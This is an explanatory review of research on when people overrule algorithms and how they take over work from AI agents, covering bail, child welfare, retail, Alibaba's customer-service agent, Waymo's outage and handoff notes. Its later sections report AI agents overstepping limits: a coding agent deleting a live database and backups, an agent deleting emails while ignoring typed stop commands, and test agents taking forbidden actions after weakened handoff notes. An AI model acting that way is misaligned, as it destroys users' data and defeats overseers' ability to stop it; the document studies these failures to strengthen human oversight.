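The researchers investigated one of the three rising alerts in detail. It warned staff that a patient with an infection was not under the right isolation precautions, and it had grown to almost 10% of all overrides, mostly at one site. A technical group found no error in its logic, but in interviews, staff explained the increase. It began around the time the Mayo Clinic ended universal masking for COVID-19. The alert was originally meant to help infection control administrators find patients to check, but it was now interrupting bedside nurses, who felt that this wasn't their job. Many of the nurses were also new.

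Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended showing the alert only to the administrators, without interrupting them. They describe the overall result as an improvement but give no override rates for the period after the change. They also call for more research on alert fatigue and patient outcomes. The study is therefore good evidence that override logs can help investigators find a fault, but much weaker evidence that fixing it helped.

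### Clickbusters

Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville measured what happened after it revised its alerts. The alerts appeared 488,425 times a week, and staff accepted only 1.5% of them, and 9.1% of those that interrupted their work. In *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support*, McCoy, Russo and colleagues describe Clickbusters, a 2020 programme that invited staff to choose alerts and improve them. Participants checked how an alert worked, read the override comments, reviewed the medical evidence and discussed changes with the people affected. The winners received a trophy and gift cards.

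Over two rounds of about three months each, 24 participants reviewed 84 alerts. They changed 42, switched off 10 and left 32 as they were. This cut the number of alerts shown each week by 71,227, or about 15%, after adjusting for changes in how often the other alerts appeared. A primary care doctor with no certification in building alerts accounted for 40,813 of that reduction by getting rid of a single unnecessary alert about managing chronic illness.

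Clickbusters clearly reduced the number of alerts, but McCoy and colleagues don't report whether staff paid more attention to the remaining ones or whether removing the others harmed any patients. To check for harm, a hospital could keep a retired alert running without showing it to clinicians, as the blood pressure trial did for its comparison group. It could then review a sample of the patients the alert would have flagged and look for harm that the alert might have prevented.

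## When people overrule an algorithm, are they usually right?

Expert reviewers approved from 29% to 100% of clinicians' alert overrides, depending on the study. Field studies that compare overrides with later events, such as a missed court date, a child's injury or a product's sales, rely less on expert opinion, but their results are also mixed. Most bail judges in one city did worse than the algorithm they overruled, while child welfare workers often noticed when a score was wrong. Merchants who sold car parts lost money by overriding one tool and made money by adjusting another.

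These tools are simpler than current AI. The ones for courts and child welfare, in use between 2016 and 2022, calculated a risk score from a fixed set of data, such as a person's age or number of past arrests.

### Bail decisions and missing outcomes

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. By law, judges had to release most defendants before trial while minimising misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests). A points-based algorithm recommended detention for about 16% of defendants. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release, which was 18% of all recommendations.

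The researchers couldn't directly check which overrides were right because, as with refused loans, nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%, depending on whether the researchers assumed that all detained defendants would have behaved well or that all would have misbehaved.

To fill the gap, they used the court's rotating shifts, which made the choice of judge close to random for people arrested at the same time and place. The judges therefore saw similar defendants, but some released just over 70% and others more than 95%. The method has three steps:

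1. Take the defendants whom the algorithm would release at a given risk cut-off. Plot each judge's release rate for this group against the misconduct rate of the people they released.
2. Extend the line to a release rate of 100%. In an invented example, if judges who release 80% of the group see 12% misconduct and those who release 90% see 13%, the line reaches 14% at full release. This estimates how the whole group would have behaved.
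3. Repeat this for other cut-offs, and compare each judge with the algorithm at the cut-off that releases the same share of defendants.

Without the matching in the last step, a lenient judge could look worse than the algorithm just for releasing more people.

The misconduct rate among defendants released by judges was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than under the algorithm. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. An estimated 69% of all judges did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random, but this figure is much less certain and could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 97%.

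The 90% is a share of judges, not of overrides. A judge who did worse overall may still have made many good overrides.

The method's main weakness is that it depends on extending the line correctly. In a more cautious version, which extended it only as far as the most lenient judge, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, points out that 62 judges is a small sample. These judges also had little information beyond a written report, although it included some facts that the algorithm didn't use, such as the defendant's address and details of the charges. They generally decided before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes.

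### Wrong scores at a child welfare hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created an unplanned test of whether people notice when an algorithm is wrong. In August 2016, the county introduced a tool to help hotline workers decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. It gave each report a score from 1 to 20, based on public records. Some database queries returned zeros by mistake, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, analysed 11,802 reports and calculated what the scores should have been.

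Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the rest. If they had followed the tool blindly, they would have investigated reports with the same displayed score equally often. After visiting, investigators accepted more than half of the families in the first group for services, compared with 15% of the others. The workers had apparently noticed risks that the displayed score did not reflect.

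Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. The tool flagged the highest-risk reports for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to override the flag. Workers overrode 34% of all flags and 43% of the flags that appeared by mistake. If the corrected score is the standard, they overrode slightly below 34% of the correct flags, so they distinguished wrong flags from correct ones only weakly.

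However, the corrected score is only the algorithm's prediction with the right inputs, and it may still be wrong about the child. Other staff made the decisions about services, and only for families that received a visit. The workers also had two advantages: they could open the records that the software had misread, and they had learned the job before the tool arrived. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well.

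A later trial measured harm to children more directly. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomly chose the families for which child welfare teams in a Colorado county could see a similar risk score. The trial covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose scores the teams could see. When teams could see the score, they didn't investigate more families overall or investigate high-scoring children more often. But the children they chose not to investigate went on to suffer less harm than when the score was hidden, which suggests that the score helped the teams choose better.

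Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams with the tool did better than the algorithm would have done alone. They had to simulate that comparison because the county could not legally or practically let the algorithm decide. The evidence for the overall reduction in harm is also fairly weak. A combined index of hospital visits fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046), and the researchers had not specified in advance how to combine the visits.

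### Merchants and car parts

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) tested overrides at a car parts retailer. The company's software recommended removing slow products from particular stores, and merchants could keep them. For each of about 4,400 products, the company followed the software in a random 15% of stores and the merchants' decisions in the rest.

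The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. They raised profits for products in the growth stage, when sales are still rising, and lowered them for mature and declining products. The gain on a typical growth product was larger than the loss on an older one, but there were too few growth products to make the average positive. The experiment covered only products the software had selected for removal, so it can't show whether merchants are good at spotting products the software should have removed but didn't.

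A second experiment found the opposite result on average. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, let 24 merchants adjust the sales forecasts that a spare parts chain fed into its inventory algorithm. Profits were 4.92% higher with the adjustments than with full automation. The two experiments also covered different decisions and products, so they don't establish that people should correct an algorithm's inputs and leave its outputs alone.

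About two-thirds of the gain came from the tenth of products with the highest gross margins, while adjustments to some low-margin products reduced profits. Among established products, merchants changed the forecasts almost as often for low-margin items (79%) as for high-margin ones (82%), but only the high-margin items showed a clear improvement in profit.

In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets found similarly mixed results in about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies. People's adjustments typically improved forecasts for just over half of products. Upward adjustments were more likely to make a forecast worse, while downward ones typically improved it, especially when they were large.

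### Information and noise

A person may know something useful and still make a forecast worse, because each adjustment also adds some noise. In the appendix to the second retail experiment, Kesavan and colleagues work out how much the person needs to know. Let ε be the algorithm's error and η the merchant's adjustment. If neither is consistently too high or too low, the variance of the final error is:

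var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2cov(ε, η)

The covariance is negative if merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. The adjustments make forecasts more accurate only if this effect outweighs the variance they add:

cov(ε, η) < −½var(η)

In the experiment, the merchants' adjustments had a variance of 2,361 and a covariance of −2,065 with the algorithm's error, so they reduced the variance of the error by about 1,770. If the covariance had been −1,000, the adjustments would still have been in the right direction on the whole, but they would have increased the variance of the error by 361.

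The bail judges differed in much the same way. The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker ones did for defendants with similar scores and criminal histories, but they differed in how they used private information, meaning facts that they had and the algorithm didn't. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances when deciding whether to require cash bail, and less weight to race. Court records show that the weaker judges were also less willing to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither predicted misconduct particularly well.

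Angelova and colleagues then built a model of each group's usual decisions, using only the data available to the algorithm. The better judges did better than their model, so their departures from habit helped. The weaker judges did worse than their model and would have made fewer mistakes if they had been consistent.

One source of inconsistency was judges' reaction to unrelated cases. After the weaker judges heard a case in which someone awaiting trial had been arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts. The better judges' release rate hardly changed.

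In child welfare, the most important information that people have and the algorithm lacks is often the report itself. The Colorado algorithm used a family's history but not the new allegation, so a child with no history might get a low score despite a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which state law requires the agency to investigate. The score also seems to have helped the teams use what they knew, since their notes mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes more often when they had it. College advisers may have a similar advantage. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a randomised trial at Georgia State University in which roughly two-thirds of advisers' interventions plausibly drew on context that the algorithm lacked.

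Experience alone did not seem to make judges better at overriding the algorithm. Their years on the bench didn't predict their performance, and those who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too. The only background factor clearly linked to performance was past work in law enforcement. Judges with that background were less likely to be in the better group.

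A lack of feedback could explain why experience didn't help. Judges can't see whether a defendant they jailed would have behaved if released, and when a released defendant is arrested again, the new case usually goes to a different judge. Angelova and colleagues suggest regularly telling judges about released defendants who misbehaved. None of these experiments tested feedback, and this kind might make judges harsher, because it would never show them the people they had jailed unnecessarily.

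### Who benefits from overrides

Overrides can also affect groups unequally. When judges reacted to a violent crime in an unrelated case, their release rate for non-white defendants fell by 10 percentage points, while the rate for white defendants barely changed. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe earlier research on bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed the tool more often. The gap between Black and white defendants grew after the tool was introduced, partly because of how judges used their freedom to ignore it.

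But human discretion doesn't always increase disparities. About a third of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city had smaller racial gaps in release than the algorithm, after the researchers accounted for differences in risk. The more accurate judges also tended to be fairer, so the less accurate ones were probably not giving up accuracy for the sake of fairness.

In Colorado, people and the algorithm seem to have corrected different biases. Without the score, teams investigated Black children at much higher rates than other children at similar levels of risk. With it, they investigated low-scoring Black children about as often as other low-scoring children. But Grimon and Mills estimate that the algorithm alone would have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children than the teams chose. The result for Black children is tentative because the sample included only about 170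 of them, less than 4% of the total. In Allegheny County, the tool made little difference to racial gaps.

An organisation that wants to detect unequal treatment needs to count harsh and lenient overrides separately for each group. If a judge jails ten Black defendants and frees ten white ones against the algorithm's advice, both groups will have ten overrides, and those totals won't show that the judge was harsher on the Black defendants.

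### Limiting discretion or keeping it

The bail study is strong evidence for limiting overrides. At the same release rates, the algorithm would have prevented about 300 cases of misconduct a year. But the study's average combines two groups of judges. The weaker judges' misconduct rate was 3.5 percentage points higher than the algorithm's, while the better judges' rate was 1.5 points lower. Banning overrides would prevent the harm done by the first group but also lose the benefit from the second.

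Letting only the better judges override would be difficult, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the better ones reliably. A retailer could more easily set rules by product, for example by allowing merchants to override only for growth products. It should test such a rule on new products first, because a pattern found by dividing up old results may not last.

Pressuring people to follow the algorithm doesn't reliably help either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges followed recommendations to detain much more often just before their re-election votes, but misconduct hardly changed.

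The best argument for letting people overrule algorithms is that algorithms occasionally fail badly. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca describe pricing software that listed a textbook for $23 million, and other software that priced thousands of products at £0.01, costing some small sellers up to £100,000. An average from an ordinary month may not include any such failure. Suppose reviewers at the refund desk lose $10 on each of 99 unnecessary overrides and then stop one mistaken payment of $5,000. The desk gains about $4,000 overall, but researchers who ended their study before the large payment would conclude that overrides only waste money.

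This argument works only if people catch the large mistakes. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* cites an experiment in which people who monitored an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. The Allegheny workers did better, but they could check the original records and were used to making decisions without a score.

It's unclear how well people would do against current AI, because even the studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly concern risk scores and sales forecasts. A language model could read the new allegation, a defendant's medical history or a supplier's plans for a new product, so it could have some of the information that made people's overrides useful. People would still know things that nobody had written down, but their advantage might be smaller. A retailer that replaced its forecasting software with such a model would need to repeat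 the experiment, starting with the growth products, where its merchants' advantage was greatest.

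## Why do people sometimes fail to recover work that an AI hands them?

An employee who takes over from an AI agent receives unfinished work, often after something has already gone wrong, whereas the bail judges and merchants received a finished recommendation they could accept or change. Even a skilled employee may fail to recover the work if they are asked to step in too late, if they are busy with someone else, or if they can't stop the agent.

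### The steps of a takeover

For a takeover to succeed, someone or something must detect the trouble and call a person. That person must then be available, understand the case and gain effective control of it. Each step can fail, and a company can measure how long each one takes.

| Step | How it can fail | What to time |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the trouble | The monitoring software has no rule for this problem | First sign of trouble to detection |
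| Calling a person | The alert goes to an inbox that nobody reads | Detection to request |
| Waiting for that person | They are handling other cases | Request to acceptance |
| Understanding the case | The summary omits what the agent has already tried | Acceptance to first useful action |
| Gaining control | The agent keeps working, or the person lacks authority | First useful action to the moment the agent stops |

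Suppose the refund agent develops a fault at 10:00 and starts paying one customer $40 every minute. The monitoring software detects the duplicates at 10:06 and pages a supervisor at 10:07. The supervisor is on another case until 10:15, works out the problem by 10:20 and stops the agent at 10:21. By then the agent has made 21 payments, worth $840. The handoff record described earlier would cover only eight of the 21 minutes, from the request to its acceptance.

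Some of these times are hard to get because someone usually has to find the first sign of trouble afterwards, by reading the transcript or the payment log. The first useful action is also only a rough sign of understanding, because a confused employee may act immediately and guess right. A company can get more accurate times by running a drill in which it triggers a harmless fault at a known time.

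### Skills that fade without use

Engineers had this problem decades before AI agents. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discussed industrial plants where a computer ran the process and an operator took over when something went wrong. An experienced operator could move the plant to a new setting smoothly, with very few actions, while a beginner overshot and had to keep correcting. But manual skill fades without practice, so an expert who had only watched the computer for a long time might perform like a beginner when taking over. Takeovers also required more skill than ordinary work, because they usually happened when something unusual was going on.

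Operators also needed to know what the plant was currently doing. Those who ran a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who took over suddenly would have to act on very little information.

Expecting operators to watch constantly is unrealistic. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can alert operators to problems, but someone still has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators write down the readings doesn't guarantee attention either, since people can copy numbers without taking them in.

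Her remedies included letting operators control the plant by hand for a short part of each shift, or practise on a simulator. Operators of the most reliable systems might need the most training, because they would get the least practice on the job. She also worried that the first people to supervise automated plants were relying on skills they had gained from years of manual work, and that later recruits would lack those skills. De-Arteaga and colleagues raised the same concern about child welfare workers hired after the risk score was introduced.

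The paper is a short argument based on earlier studies, mostly of physical control tasks, and not all of it applies to office work. A refund reviewer doesn't need a plant operator's fine timing, but they do need to know what the agent has promised the customer. They may also have forgotten the rules for a kind of claim that the agent normally settles alone.

### Takeovers at Alibaba

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba on what happens when workers take over from an AI agent mid-conversation. It analyses 680,676 customer service chats held in August 2024 on Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping site. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise an agent from 15 August while also handling other chats themselves, and 345 to work without it.

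The agent used a large language model and handled only standard problems, which made up 5.8% of all chats in the data. Each of its chats was assigned to a worker who remained responsible for the result. Workers typically had about three chats open at once, so a worker called on for help was often already talking to someone else.

Two monitoring programs ran alongside the agent. One looked for requests the agent couldn't handle, and the other for signs that the customer was frustrated or doubted the service. When either detected a problem, it transferred the chat to the worker. Workers could also take over on their own initiative.

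To estimate how well the takeovers worked, Wang and colleagues paired 11,069 of the agent's chats with similar chats that people in the other group had handled from the start. They matched the chats on problem type, the customer's and worker's histories, and the tone and urgency of the customer's first message. The table shows how the agent's chats differed from their matches.

| What happened in the agent's chat | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat contacts within 7 days | Rating (1 to 5) |
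|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software escalated a technical problem | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software escalated a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
| Supervisor took over unprompted | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points (uncertain) | −0.524 |
| No escalation | 35.0% | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.858 |

The paper reports the durations as differences in logarithms, which only approximate percentages. The exact conversion gives increases in chat length of about 21%, 50% and 10% for the three kinds of takeover, and a decrease of about 48% for chats without a takeover.

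After a technical escalation, customers were about as satisfied as if a person had helped them from the start, and no more likely to come back with the same problem. Workers could evidently recover these chats, though this took some extra time. When the software escalated a frustrated customer, the chat took longer, and the customer was less satisfied and more likely to come back with the same problem.

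### Late calls and less effort

Escalations for customer frustration tended to come late in the chat, when customers were already quite negative. Technical escalations and supervisors' own interventions came much earlier. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that the agent exchanged about seven rounds of messages with a frustrated customer before the worker took over, compared with three or four in the other takeovers. Some delay is unavoidable with this kind of monitoring, because the software can't detect frustration until the customer expresses it.

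Workers also seem to have put less effort into these chats. They sent an average of 8.9 messages after taking over from the agent, compared with about 10 in other takeovers. An AI model that graded the transcripts rated workers as proactive in 44% of frustration escalations and about 57% of the others. Workers also asked fewer useful questions and offered weaker solutions, but showed about as much empathy.

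Wang and colleagues suggest that the workers had given up on these customers. They compare this to learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because they believe their efforts make no difference. That is plausible, but the study didn't measure what the workers believed. An angry customer may also leave before the worker can do much. Pay could have contributed too. Alibaba paid a quality bonus for chats that the agent couldn't take, but the paper describes only a per-chat payment for chats that it could take, so workers may have had little financial reason to spend longer on a difficult customer.

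Alibaba randomly chose which workers supervised the agent, but it could not randomly choose which chats would escalate or why. This matters most for the frustrated customers. The matched chats began with similar messages, but many of those customers probably never became angry. So the comparison mixes the effect of a late takeover with the effect of selecting the agent's angriest customers, some of whom might have been just as angry with a person.

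The advantage of supervisors' own interventions is also less certain than it looks. Few customers left ratings, and the difference between the 0.928-point drop after frustration escalations and the 0.524-point drop after supervisors' interventions could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence of a difference in repeat contacts, which rose by 6 points after frustration escalations and may have fallen by 3.2 after supervisors' interventions. But supervisors may have chosen chats that were easier to save. Alibaba could test whether calling a worker earlier helps by having the software do so at milder signs of frustration in a random half of chats.

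### Low ratings without a takeover

Ratings also fell by 0.858 points in chats where nobody took over, almost as much as after a frustration escalation, so bad takeovers can't explain all the dissatisfaction with the agent. Customers were no more likely to contact Alibaba again about the same problem, which is why Wang and colleagues think customers disliked how the agent communicated. A manager who counted every chat without an escalation as a success would have missed this drop.

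Ratings rose slightly, by 0.091 points, for chats that the supervising workers handled entirely themselves, apparently because the workers switched away from them less often. These chats far outnumbered the agent's, and neither ratings nor repeat contacts clearly changed across all chats combined.

Alibaba could instead have some workers only supervise the agent. Wang and colleagues suggest that these specialists might step in sooner, but could lose touch with ordinary customer problems and become exhausted by dealing with angry people all day. This loss of skill is similar to the one in Bainbridge's plants. The experiment didn't test this arrangement.

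The results also come from an agent that Alibaba developed in May 2024. People had to finish 65% of its chats. A current agent could probably resolve many of those alone, so the figures are a poor forecast of how often agents need help today. People could still join a chat only after the customer is angry, because the timing depends on the monitoring rule as well as on the agent.

### Stops that don't work

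At Alibaba, the worker gained full control of the chat after the transfer, which doesn't always happen. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classified 695 incidents from two public collections of AI failures and identified 12 kinds of failure, several of which could occur in one incident. It also recorded whether the user took part in each of the agent's contributions (low autonomy) or the agent took the lead (high autonomy).

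In 42 incidents, someone recognised the problem and tried to stop the agent, overrule it or bring in a person, but did not regain control. Of these, 25 were at low autonomy and 17 at high. The low-autonomy cases include users of the companion chatbot Replika, which kept making sexual advances after users rejected them, so the category covers more than failed handoffs at work.

The high-autonomy cases include the inbox deletion that Yan also recounts. The researcher sent stop commands from her phone but had to get to her computer to shut down the program, and by then she had permanently lost more than 200 emails. She had noticed the problem, understood it and was free to act, but she had no working stop control. A stop command typed into a chat is one more instruction for the agent to process, so it can fail along with the agent. A separate switch that ends the program or cuts off its access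 is safer, and a company can test it by counting how many more actions the agent takes after someone presses it.

In another 60 incidents, 54 of them at high autonomy, the failure was visible but nobody had a real chance to stop it before it took effect. In one, a coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in roughly nine seconds. Even an attentive engineer would have struggled to read the command and react in that time. For failures that unfold within seconds, Bainbridge advised relying on an automatic response, and not building the system at all if that is impossible and the possible damage is unacceptable. For a database, the simplest protection is to deny the agent permission to delete it.

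These counts show what kinds of failure occur, but not how often. Nobody knows how many times people successfully stopped an agent over the same period, so the 42 cases can't be converted into a failure rate. The collections depend on public reports, which favour severe harm, consumer products and English-language news. A company that catches a failure internally will rarely publicise it. The search also missed some relevant cases. When Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the 2,775 records they had initially passed over, they found 23 that belonged in the study.

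The 60 incidents are concentrated at high autonomy, which makes sense because an agent that works alone can finish an action before anyone sees it. But this pattern doesn't show how much autonomy raises the risk, because the high-autonomy incidents also come mostly from later years, when agents were more capable and journalists may have been reporting on them differently.

### Too many calls at once

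A company can have good staff and working controls and still fail if too many cases need help at once. This happened to Waymo, which runs self-driving taxis, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025.

Waymo's cars treat an unlit traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), these employees answer the cars' requests but don't drive the cars or watch them continuously, and the car's software can reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 were on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43.

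That ratio works if requests are spread out. Suppose the staff can answer 10 requests a minute. If nine arrive each minute, most cars will get an answer fairly quickly. If 12 arrive, the queue will grow by two every minute, and after an hour a new request will be behind 120 others and wait 12 minutes. A power cut is likely to cause this kind of backlog because it gives many cars the same problem at once.

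In Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in requests for confirmation. The resulting backlog delayed some answers and added to congestion. Waymo (2026) gave a more detailed account to the California Public Utilities Commission:

- Traffic signals began to go dark around noon, without notable problems for the cars at first.
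- At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars stood at dark intersections waiting for confirmation.
- At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its taxi service.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car couldn't proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff or others had to retrieve the rest. Waymo cautions that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that it can't tell without expert review whether a car needed the help.

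The city's records suggest the trouble began earlier. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes firefighters who reached the burning substation that had caused the power cut at about 2:20 pm and had to move a Waymo car that was blocking traffic. Another stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended service, because cars already on the road still had to get out of the way.

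Emergency staff who needed Waymo to move a car had to wait in a second queue. Between roughly 3 and 8 pm, dispatchers made 31 calls to the company's hotline for emergency services, totaling 2 hours and 36 minutes. The calls averaged about five minutes, but one lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. A company that tracked only its average response time could overlook that call, even though it mattered most.

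Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety quoted by Fortune (2025), called the event an "operational management failure" rather than an apparent software failure in the cars. But the cars' design also contributed, because it determined what they did while they waited. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, law professor Smith distinguishes a vehicle that keeps moving safely or reaches a safe state while it waits for help from one that simply pauses. A car that pulls over can wait ten minutes without much harm, but one that stops in the middle of an intersection obstructs everyone else.

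Waymo's changes mostly aim to reduce the number of calls and detect a surge sooner. The company can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so they send fewer requests. A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals also triggers an internal alert. According to the county transportation authority (SFCTA), Waymo also described a system for prioritising operational problems at a city hearing in March 2026, but declined to say when it would increase capacity to improve response times.

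Reducing requests makes sense if most of the confirmations were unnecessary. Waymo says it introduced them out of caution when its service was new, and they may no longer have suited a much larger fleet. But removing a confirmation also removes a human check. Judging whether that is justified requires knowing how often remote staff told a car not to go, and how often they were right. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of seven self-driving companies, including Waymo, told a US senator how often their remote staff intervene.

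## What information is lost when work changes hands?

An employee who takes over in time, with full control of the case, can still fail because they don't know what has already happened. Suppose the refund agent passes on the case of a customer whose $180 coffee machine arrived cracked. The customer has refused a replacement twice. They have also asked their bank to reverse the payment, so a refund now could pay them twice. The agent sends the employee this note:

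> The customer is unhappy about a broken coffee machine. A replacement was discussed, but the customer wants a refund. There may be a bank dispute, which the payments team can confirm later. Please resolve this today.

The employee would probably offer a third replacement and then pay the $180. The note mentions the dispute, but only as something to tidy up afterwards. Here is a better note for the same case:

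| What the receiver needs | Entry |
|---|---|
| The original request | Full refund of $180. The customer does not want a replacement. |
| What the agent did and what failed | Checked the order and photographs, which show a cracked water tank. Offered a replacement twice; the customer refused. |
| The present state | Nobody has paid anything yet. The customer has a return label and expects a reply today. |
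| Limits that still apply | Do not pay until the payments team confirms that the bank has not returned the money. Until then, promise an answer by noon tomorrow. |
| Why the agent is passing it on | The agent cannot see bank disputes. |
| What is uncertain | Whether the dispute also covers a $30 grinder in the same order. |

*Agentic Metacognition* (Xu, 2025) gives a similar list for agents that hand work to people: the request, the conversation, partial results, the state of the task and the reason for the handoff. The list has no separate item for limits or doubts, and the employee needs both here.

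Software can fill in some entries from the case log, such as whether anyone has paid. Others, such as a promise made by phone, may exist only in someone's memory. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) compared the two sources on 13 half-finished tasks. Participants worked under time pressure and then wrote a report for a successor. Reports that combined the participant's account with the system log preserved more useful information than either source alone. The researchers estimated usefulness with a formula, and nobody took over the tasks.

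### Rediscovering earlier work

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, measured the extra effort that a poor handoff causes. They stopped an AI coding agent partway through 75 software problems, at up to three points: after its first change to the code, after its first test result, and after its first change following a failed test. A second agent continued from each of the resulting 181 handoff points in four separate runs, each with different information about the earlier work. One run provided a structured note with fixed fields, including the changed files, the latest test result, the remaining uncertainty and a recommended next action.

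The table shows the share of problems solved and the median number of events, which are actions by the second agent and responses from its tools. Three fairly small models served as the second agent, for a total of 2,172 runs.

| What the second agent received | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 99 events, 46.4% solved | 49 events, 42.5% solved | 175 events, 34.3% solved |
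| Files and a summary | 53 events, 51.4% solved | 33 events, 44.2% solved | 123 events, 43.6% solved |
| Files and a structured note | 55 events, 50.8% solved | 39 events, 43.6% solved | 125 events, 44.8% solved |
| Files and the full log | 41 events, 52.5% solved | 21 events, 49.2% solved | 73 events, 49.2% solved |

Either kind of note cut the number of events by 20% to 46%, and the full log cut it by 57% to 59%. The effect on results was less consistent. With notes, only Devstral's success rate clearly improved, and the smaller gains for Qwen and Gemma could be due to chance.

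Some of the benefit came from protecting finished work. At 61 of the 181 points, the first agent had already fixed the problem. Devstral broke 14 of these 61 fixes when it received only the files, and one when it had a summary.

The structured notes, which had fixed fields, did about as well as ordinary summaries in this experiment. They can also omit important information. In one task, the structured note left it unclear whether the tests had passed, and the agent that received it failed, while the agents with the summary or the full log succeeded. Each was run only once, so luck may partly explain the difference. The figures also don't include the work of writing the notes.

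### When a firm limit becomes a suggestion

The first coffee machine note mentioned the bank dispute but left out the instruction not to pay. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of loss in 1,296 runs, repeating a smaller set of invented office tasks under different conditions and with different AI models. In one task, an agent must not send a document outside the company without a security review. One AI call correctly identifies the restriction, another writes a handoff note, and a third chooses an action without seeing the full policy. In the published example, the note describes the missing approval as a formality, and the last agent asks to send the document.

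The researchers varied how the note came about. These are some of the conditions:

| How the restriction reached the note | Notes that weakened it | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|
| Copied in full | 0% | 0% |
| Shortened, with fixed fields kept | 27.8% | 0% |
| Fitted into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Left for the next agent to resolve | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Summarised through several simulated stages | 97.2% | 31.9% |

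The researchers then repaired 64 damaged notes by restoring the instruction to stop, what has to happen first, who can approve the action, and what to do in the meantime. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. Without the stop instruction, they fell to 7.0%, but they still fell to zero when any one of the other three facts was left out. In a related test, adding only the missing requirement left forbidden actions at 73.4%, while adding only the stop instruction eliminated them. It therefore seems important to write "do not pay" and not just "dispute unconfirmed".

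Telling the last agent to check for authorisation also worked, cutting forbidden actions to 1.6% even though the damaged notes were unchanged. But anyone else who later relied on those notes without the same warning could still take a forbidden action.

Sun and colleagues designed the conditions to put pressure on the limit, so these percentages aren't estimates of how often ordinary handoffs lose one. They also instructed the last agent to obey explicit restrictions and treat caveats as optional, which partly explains the perfect result after repair.

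### A missing field name

Handoffs can also lose small technical details. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) asked AI models to build agents for business tasks, such as checking documents for policy violations. In the researchers' own set-up, a coordinating agent passed the programming to a second agent, which saw only the coordinator's written instructions.

In one build, the coordinator had information that documents would arrive in a field called "file_data", but it described the text to the programming agent only as "whatever is in the input". The programming agent guessed three other field names, so the finished program never read the contract it was supposed to review.

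The researchers found this loss in 29 of 292 builds, or 9.9%. The true rate of lost context is probably higher, because they could reliably check only for exact field names. Twenty-four of these losses were in the document-checking task, where the affected builds averaged 0.18 out of 1, compared with 0.44 for the rest. Some of that gap is probably due to the models themselves, since weaker models lost the field name more often and also tended to build worse agents. Two of the strongest models, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, never lost it.

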